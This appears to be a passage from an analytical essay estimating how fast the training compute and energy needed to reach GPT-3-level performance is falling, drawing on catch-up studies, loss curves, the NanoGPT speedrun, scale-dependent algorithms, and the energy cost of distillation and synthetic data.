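Ho and colleagues' data ended in 2023. The December 2025 catch-up analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers the next two years, using the cheapest-model method. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line at each of twelve levels:

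| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
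| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 5.7-fold |

The median of the twelve rates is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, giving no weight to the last three levels, and got 57-fold. The published range of 16- to 60-fold comes from these two results.

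The higher figure depends heavily on the level of 45, without which the weighted average drops from 57-fold to 25-fold. The record-setters at that level span less than seven months, during which the fitted line falls about 300-fold. Extrapolating that fall to a full year gives the 30,000-fold figure.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the results depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Shah thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them. Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the objection was wrong, but noted that removing only two models had still changed the average considerably.

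Shah had other reasons to think the method overestimates progress. Later developers may train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks, and contamination may get worse over time. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. Newer models also use *reasoning* more often, which means they generate intermediate steps before an answer. Scher asked why that should count against the method, since training a model to reason could be a form of software progress. Shah was concerned that reasoning uses extra compute for each question, which a count of training FLOP doesn't include.

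Shah and Scher disagreed less than their argument suggested. Shah thought that threefold a year was too low for catch-up, and that a 16- to 26-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a benchmark score was reasonable or slightly high. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah predicted that a year later the lowest training compute of any model scoring at least 65 would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The central estimate implies a nearly 13-fold fall, to about the compute used to train GPT-3. That date has passed, but judging the forecast requires a reliable FLOP count for the qualifying model that used the least compute, and its score on the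 same version of the index. Until both are available, the forecast is evidence only of what two informed people expected.

### Estimates that count different things

In the same newsletter essay, Ho's own best guess was that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. This is far above the 2024 study's estimate of 2.7-fold, partly because it includes gains from *post-training*, the stages that follow pretraining. One such stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Ho considers the evidence poor and says the guess could easily change.

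A comparison at GPT-3's own scale gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match that score. It estimated that the compute needed fell 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to about 40- to 4,000-fold over the five years between the models.

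*The Price of Progress* estimates that software progress is about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Those prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, not to train it, so they only indirectly support a similar rate in training.

Patel and Han (2026) provide the most controlled evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold reduction over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill's objection doesn't apply because the researchers chose the compute, but the experiment leaves out any methods companies keep secret.

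Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 gives almost the same result. Seven years after the original run, it used about one-seventieth of the FLOP, a 1.8-fold reduction per year, although the original's FLOP count is uncertain. Both comparisons involve small models, and the savings may differ at GPT-3's scale.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. Ho's 10-fold estimate includes post-training, while Patel and Han measure pretraining with public methods. The GPT-3 level excludes models fine-tuned on instructions, and GPT-3 had no reinforcement learning, so the pretraining estimates are better suited to forecasting the crossing date.

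### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

All these estimates describe the past, and progress may have sped up since. The main evidence for a speedup is a record of OpenAI's pretraining losses that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

OpenAI measured each loss on a fixed set of code from its own software, which it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss into a typical probability for the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for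 GPT-4, which correspond to 37% and 40%. A later model that began producing major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

The loss fell slowly for years and then much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, which evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

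Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's losses and discusses the drawbacks of using them to limit AI development. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

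That flat period suggests a simple explanation for OpenAI's acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model completed around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI's engineers had solved the problems, they could apply all that research at once and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, which is consistent with this account.

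Some of the change may also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI didn't adjust for the new way of splitting text it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the same text equally well. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 per new token. Failing to adjust for this could hide progress made between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look more sudden. It wouldn't explain a fall among models that all split text in the same way.

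The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, that newer models may predict code better simply because developers now train them on more of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 publicly downloadable models on code, web text and other material. The results on the three types of text correlated strongly, which makes Ord's explanation less likely. But Ivanov couldn't repeat OpenAI's measurements, and OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small.

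Broader measures of capability show no matching acceleration in early 2026. Techkoll reports that the trends in METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, did not change when the trend in OpenAI's loss did. Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how effectively they use extra tokens when answering, which can change their benchmark scores without changing their pretraining loss.

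AI capabilities had already accelerated once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to several developments at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. One of its four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic each accelerated only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's later acceleration could be the delayed effect of the same shift to reinforcement learning, not a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

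Gains of this kind barely appear in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and its successor o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates that among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of recent progress in those models may therefore have come from outside pretraining, and most of that half would not help a developer reach the GPT-3 level.

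### Why a frontier loss curve gives no fixed-level rate

The FLOP needed to reach a fixed level may not have started to fall seven times faster, even if OpenAI's loss did. A frontier model's loss depends on both how much compute its developer used and how good its software was, and the curve shows their combined effect.

In the invented example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20, and a year of better software lowers it by 0.10, as much as a 3.2-fold increase in compute would. If a company uses the same amount of compute every year, its loss falls by 0.10 a year. If it then increases compute 30-fold in a single year, the loss falls by 0.40 that year, four times as fast, even though software progress is still 3.2-fold.

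To measure how fast better software reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level, we need two models with the same loss, released at different times, and the training FLOP of each. OpenAI's record contains some promising pairs. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, and the later GPT-5.5 had similar losses. If GPT-5.5 took far fewer FLOP to train, the difference would directly measure software progress near the frontier. But the published chart plots loss only against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP.

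The record also starts with GPT-3.5, so it contains no model at the GPT-3 level. A method that saves compute in a very large run might save less in a small one, and other developers can't use it while it remains secret. The 2026 acceleration is therefore a reason to allow for faster future progress, but not to multiply the earlier rates by seven.

### Low, central and high rates

Rates of 2-, 3- and 10-fold a year cover most of the plausible range. Applying each one to GPT-3's training compute from 2020 to 2024 provides a check, because the result can be compared with what developers achieved:

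| Case | Fall in FLOP per year | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | Implied FLOP to match GPT-3 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2-fold | 12 months | 3.3 years | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Central | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| High | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 year | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The low rate has the most direct support, as it is close to Patel and Han's 1.9-fold, the 1.8-fold fall for GPT-2 and the 2.2-fold fall for GPT-3's MMLU score. These comparisons probably miss some progress because they exclude secret methods and, for GPT-3, because nobody was trying to set a record. Li and colleagues' long run beat GPT-3's MMLU score with about half the FLOP that the low rate implies.

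The central rate of threefold is slightly above Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold and within the 2- to 5-fold range from gpt-oss-20b. It implies that matching GPT-3 would take 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is between Li and colleagues' public result and the 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP that one estimate suggests OpenAI could have achieved privately. A threefold rate therefore reasonably describes what the best developers could do, though no published run has matched GPT-3 with so little compute.

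The high rate fits the past badly, because it implies that in 2024 a developer could have matched GPT-3 with 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, fewer than Karpathy used in January 2026 to match the much weaker GPT-2. It is still worth considering for the future, because it is Ho's best guess for all of training and is below Scher's median for catch-up. Pachocki also considers it conceivable that pretraining will see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. If those advances also work in small training runs and become public, the compute needed to reach the GPT-3 level could fall much faster than it has so far.

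## Whether software gains apply at GPT-3's scale

The FLOP needed to reach a fixed level falls two- or threefold a year, but that rate is an average over models of very different sizes. Some improvements save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. The best public methods match GPT-3's MMLU score with about 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute in a recent frontier run, so a rate derived from the largest runs may not apply at that scale.

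### Gains that grow with compute

If we plot loss against training compute on a logarithmic scale, each training method gives a roughly straight falling line. A new method saves the same factor of compute at every scale if its line is parallel to the old one, and a growing factor if its line is steeper.

Suppose that an old method and a new one both reach a loss of 3.6 with 10¹⁸ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by 0.2 with the old method and by 0.3 with the new one:

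| Loss to reach | Old method | New method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | none |
| 3.0 | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10-fold |
| 2.4 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100-fold |

The saving grows from nothing to 100-fold even though nobody has improved the new method. A researcher comparing models from several years in which budgets grew could mistake this for a steady series of inventions.

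Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A modern way of encoding word order, for example, made training 1.4 times as efficient. No single change they tested improved efficiency by as much as fourfold.

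Multiplying the separate gains from four newer components predicted a 3.4-fold saving in compute, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.3 times as much compute as the modern one. An old component may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, so testing components one at a time would exaggerate the value of the newer ones. Estimates that multiply separate gains, such as the 170-fold saving suggested for OpenAI, may be too high for the same reason.

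### From LSTMs to transformers

The large gain came from replacing LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with transformers. Before 2017, the leading language models were often LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of it. A transformer can use every earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at eight sizes on web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. The LSTMs had up to 11 million parameters and the transformers up to 29 million. The researchers put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for both types, which controls how much each correction changes the parameters.

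A transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a transformer needed about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and an LSTM needed 26 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that loss cannot fall below 1.9, however much a model trains. Their fitted curve for transformers implies that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by about 19%. The two measured ratios imply a cut of about 14% for LSTMs.

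They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value on a trend through notable models. At that scale, the change to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 725, a better balance between model size and data by 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. Together these give a 6,930-fold gain since 2012, or 2.23-fold a year.

The savings from software innovations depend heavily on scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the same set of innovations yields a 21,400-fold saving at the compute frontier Gundlach and colleagues project for 2025, but only a 155-fold saving at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the gain, measured logarithmically, to innovations that save more at larger scales, according to the summary of the version of their paper accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.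 An earlier review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

The exact figures are much less certain than the direction. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes grow over that range. For example, raising the exponent for the LSTM results from about 0.066 to 0.070 would roughly halve the extrapolated gain.

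LSTMs may also have had room to improve. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If other settings matter as much, the true gap between LSTMs and transformers could be smaller. A revised version of the paper lowers the total gain to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, with a range of 485- to 35,860-fold depending on the assumptions.

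### What is left for a model that was already a transformer

GPT-3 was already a transformer, so switching from LSTMs to transformers cannot reduce the energy needed to match it. Without the 725-fold gain from that switch, the total software gain falls from 6,930-fold to less than tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much measured progress depends on the baseline by imagining a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. These models seem to become 63% more efficient each year as compute grows when the baseline is an LSTM, but they show no progress against ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient.

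The largest remaining item in the study is the balance between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as *Chinchilla scaling* after the model they trained. They fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

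N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so most of the avoidable error came from too little text. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

Meta's LLaMA-13B, trained on about a trillion tokens, is close to that recipe, so most of its fourfold saving in FLOP probably came from correcting GPT-3's imbalance. The threefold figure is uncertain, because constants that other researchers fitted in 2024 to the same experiments would make it only about 1.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate is nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but it is for a hypothetical model that follows the old rule exactly.

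| Change | Saving for the GPT-3 level |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | None, because GPT-3 already had it |
| Better balance of size and data | About 3-fold |
| Newer transformer components | At most about 1.3-fold |
| Better data | About 3- to 10-fold |
| Mixture of experts | 2-fold or more |

The range for data comes from Gundlach and colleagues' reading of experiments by Li and colleagues. Most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own. Their long training run beat GPT-3's MMLU score with 28 times fewer FLOP. Dividing 28 by the savings from balance and newer components leaves a gain of about sevenfold from data, which is within the range.

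Without the one-time saving from a better balance, the reduction over four years is about ninefold instead of 28-fold, or 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold.

Mixture of experts is the largest of the table's items that Li and colleagues did not use. Gundlach and colleagues put its saving at about twofold, but Forethought cites one study that found 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10²⁰. Those two studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute. A 2- to 7-fold saving would cut Li and colleagues' run to between 1.6 × 10²¹ and 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 3.5 MWh a brain uses by age 20 is enough for 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP on H100s with 16-bit numbers, so this change alone might be enough to match GPT-3's MMLU score with that much energy. However, mixture of experts can be harder to run efficiently, which would cancel some of the saving.

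### Better data in small and large models

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of training data. Patel and Han tested this by pairing recipes and datasets from different years, for example training a model with a 2019 recipe on 2025 data, or the reverse.

The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and was filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

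The rate of 1.9-fold a year from this experiment assumes that the 12-fold saving from newer data and the 3.7-fold saving from newer recipes multiply. Patel and Han tested this by predicting each model's score as the sum of one effect for its recipe and another for its data, which explained 88% of the variation. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, effects that add together in the score correspond to compute savings that multiply, so the assumption is reasonable.

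Patel and Han give two reasons why better data might help larger models less. A small model can store little, so it benefits from training on only the best text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training once on a larger, less selective collection. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

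GPT-3's level seems to be below the point where this matters much. Li and colleagues kept only the top 10% of their documents and trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han, and their choice of data still changed MMLU scores by more than 13 points between models of the same size. Gains from better data may therefore last longer at GPT-3's level than for frontier models, which need far more text than strict filtering leaves.

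Advances in model design may help less at GPT-3's scale. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design has made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Those advances matter little to a developer who wants to match GPT-3 cheaply.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public contest to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s is called the NanoGPT speedrun. Its organisers, Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (*Modded-NanoGPT*, 2024), measure the loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for each correct token. Contestants can't change the text, and they must repeat the run often enough to show that the average result meets the target.

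The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters:

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15-fold |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19-fold |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31-fold |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68-fold |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400-fold |

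Progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) notes that the record training time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 before falling again. Up to March 2026, training time fell nearly sevenfold a year. Over the whole contest, it fell 12-fold a year, or 5.7-fold a year excluding the final record.

These rates are far above the 1.9-fold from Patel and Han's experiment, mainly because the contestants began by catching up with existing research. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026 by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6-fold. METR also cites two analyses that compare the records with the original GPT-2 of 2019. In both, the FLOP needed fell by only 1.6- to 1.7-fold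 a year over that longer period.

Tuning for one target produces gains that may not be useful elsewhere. One contestant cut the time from 214 to 204 seconds by changing a constant that limits how confident the model's predictions can be. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to changes that were fairly simple or took only moderate expertise, such as upgrading a software library.

The latest record is the clearest example. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the time sixfold by giving the model retrieved hints based on *n-grams*, short sequences of consecutive tokens. Brunborg calculates that this step was a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025. Looking up which tokens tend to follow a phrase can lower the average error on web text, but it may do much less to raise a model's score on an exam such as MMLU.

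Very short runs are also a poor guide to energy because the recorded time excludes some preparation. At the power assumed earlier for an eight-H100 server, the first run used about 7.4 kilowatt-hours and the latest used 18 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 55 minutes. But according to the contest's instructions in early 2025, compiling the program would take about five minutes the first time someone ran it, 45 times as long as the current record.

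Some of the gains carry over to larger models. In October 2024, when the record stood at 12 to 13 minutes, Jordan and colleagues applied their method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the full-size GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier reproduction. The method had made training about 3.6 times faster on the small model, and it cut the cost 2.5-fold on one 12 times larger. Developers of frontier-scale models have also adopted Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that came out of the contest. Jordan and colleagues concede that some other techniques are unlikely to work at larger scales.

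Nobody has run a contest like this for the GPT-3 level. If someone did, the energy needed to reach that level might fall quickly for a year or two as contestants combined existing methods. That would be a reason to start a forecast lower, but not to expect a faster decline for decades afterwards.

### Counting each saving once

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that core training methods have improved much more slowly than most estimates suggest. He guesses that, beyond the transformer itself, better designs and training methods have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats other advances separately, including better data and techniques for handling long texts. The long-text techniques are important for current models but irrelevant here, since GPT-3 could read only about 2,000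 tokens at a time.

Byrnes tested this account against Karpathy's 600-fold cheaper reproduction of GPT-2, and suggested one way to split the saving:

- cheaper hardware, 6-fold;
- better designs and training methods, 5-fold;
- better use of the hardware, 2.5-fold;
- better data, 8-fold.

Only the savings from training methods and data reduce the FLOP needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.8-fold estimated earlier from the two runs' FLOP. But Byrnes chose the numbers to show that the account could fit the total, so the match isn't independent evidence for the account. Byrnes had also raised the estimate for core methods from between 3- and 5-fold to 10-fold after readers commented on an earlier version.

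Keeping utilisation and shorter number formats separate from software progress matters more than the exact numbers, because the equation for training energy already includes them in delivered efficiency. A forecast that also included them in software progress would count the same saving twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys more chips and whose utilisation then falls from 60% to 40%, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers restore utilisation to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold gain in software, although its chips are no better used than before the purchase.

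The measured rate also depends on how much compute grows between measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company instead tests the new methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, they match what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5.

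Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. It would be much larger if they waited until compute had grown 1,000-fold. But even a small yearly difference compounds over a long forecast. In the example, five years at 3.3-fold would give about four times the total saving of five years at 2.5-fold.

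Frontier training runs get larger over time, but each improvement lets developers match GPT-3 with a smaller run, where the next scale-dependent improvement saves less compute. In Davidson's invented figures, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold saving at 10²⁵. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 1.4-fold at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.8-fold at 10²². A rate near twofold a year is therefore better supported for the GPT-3 level than threefold, and even twofold may become hard to sustain as the runs shrink.

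## Energy spent outside the final training run

The training energies given so far are *narrow counts*, which cover only the final run. A *wide count* adds the energy used to generate training data, run experiments and make the chips. It may also include part of the energy used to train any stronger model whose output the developers relied on.

### How a strong model makes a small one cheap

In distillation, the existing model is the *teacher* and the new one is the *student*. Ordinary text shows a student only which word the author chose. A teacher can also supply a probability for every word that would have fitted, so the student learns more from each example. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with the last word missing. Google's BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life"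 and lower ones to many other reasonable endings.

Sanh and colleagues used BERT to train DistilBERT, which has 40% fewer parameters but keeps 97% of BERT's score on nine language tests. Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, which comes to 0.26 MWh at the power Patterson and colleagues report for V100s.

Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, but the DistilBERT paper doesn't give BERT's training compute. The 3% matches the paper's comparison with RoBERTa, a different model that took a full day to train on 1,024 V100 GPUs. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on BERT's predictions and also took its starting parameters from every second layer of BERT. When they started from random parameters instead, the score fell by 3.7 points.

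A teacher model can also write the student's training text, called *synthetic data*. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, learned mostly from textbook-style synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li et al., 2023) reports that training it took 1,500 hours of A100 time, compared with more than 80,000 for LLaMA-7B. With the overhead assumed earlier for A100s, phi-1.5's training used 1.2 MWh, about a third of what a brain uses by age 20. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because finishing in 1,500 hours would require the chips to run at about 70% of their peak speed. The model scored 37.6% on MMLU, below GPT-3's level.

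The 1.2 MWh also excludes the energy used to generate about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text. Microsoft did not report that energy. The company used GPT-3.5 to generate text for the earlier phi-1, but *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) omits some details of the process for proprietary reasons.

Cosmopedia, an open project that followed the phi-1.5 recipe, gives an idea of the missing amount. Its developers used more than 10,000 H100-hours to generate 25 billion tokens, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. We can convert those hours into energy using measurements from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), in which H100s drew about 600 watts when generating text and up to 649 watts in pretraining. Including the rest of the data centre brings the power to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

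Generating Cosmopedia therefore took at least 13 MWh, or about 10 MWh for every 20 billion tokens. If Microsoft's text took a similar amount of energy per token, generating it used eight or nine times as much energy as training phi-1.5.

### Three ways to charge for the teacher

We can charge a student for none of its teacher's energy, for the energy the teacher used to produce the training data, or for a share of the teacher's own training as well. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, express these choices in a formula, which in simplified form is:

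total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The first term covers the student's training, the second covers the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and the third covers the teacher's training. The second term has a factor of two because the teacher makes predictions without calculating corrections. Leaving the teacher out of the count removes the last two terms.

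Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, then fitted an equation to the results. They found that if the teacher's training isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain budget, which is larger for larger students. But if the budget must also cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training on the same total budget always gives a better model. Distillation therefore saves energy overall only when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

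*It's All Training* (2026) describes how the AI company PleIAs used language models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and other exercises. The company then trained four models on this data, including Baguettotron-600M, which has about 600 million parameters. The paper divides the chip time used to generate the data equally among the four models.

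At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the energy for Baguettotron-600M is:

| What the count includes | H100-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 843 | 1.1 MWh |
| Its training and a quarter of the data generation | 2,379 | 3.1 MWh |
| Its training and all of the data generation | 6,988 | 9.1 MWh |
| Its training, a quarter of the data generation and 1% of a teacher's training | – | 10 MWh |
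| Its training, a quarter of the data generation and all of a teacher's training | – | about 690 MWh |

The last two rows use Meta's Llama 3 8B as a stand-in for the teacher because it is similar in size to the models that wrote the text. Training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 690 MWh at the H100's 16-bit efficiency.

The total can be above or below the brain's 3.5 MWh depending on how we divide the teacher's training energy, and no rule is clearly right. An equal split adds 6.9 MWh to each student if there are 100 of them, or 0.07 MWh if there are 10,000. We could also divide the energy in proportion to the text the teacher generates. If a popular teacher generated 100 billion tokens a day for a year, PleIAs' data would account for 0.2% of its output and therefore 1.5 MWh of its training energy, or about 0.4 MWh for each of the four students.

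PleIAs also made 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare the models that wrote the data. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, these would add only 0.03 MWh. Even if each request used ten times as much, they would add only about 0.3 MWh.

The synthetic data greatly improved the model's scores. PleIAs trained two more models of the same design on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. They averaged 25–26% on 22 multiple-choice tests, about what guessing would give, while Baguettotron-600M averaged 42%. They took about as long to train as Baguettotron-600M, so counting only the final training run, the better model seems to need no extra energy. With a quarter of the data generation included, it took more than twice as much energy as either of the others.

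### Experiments and failed runs

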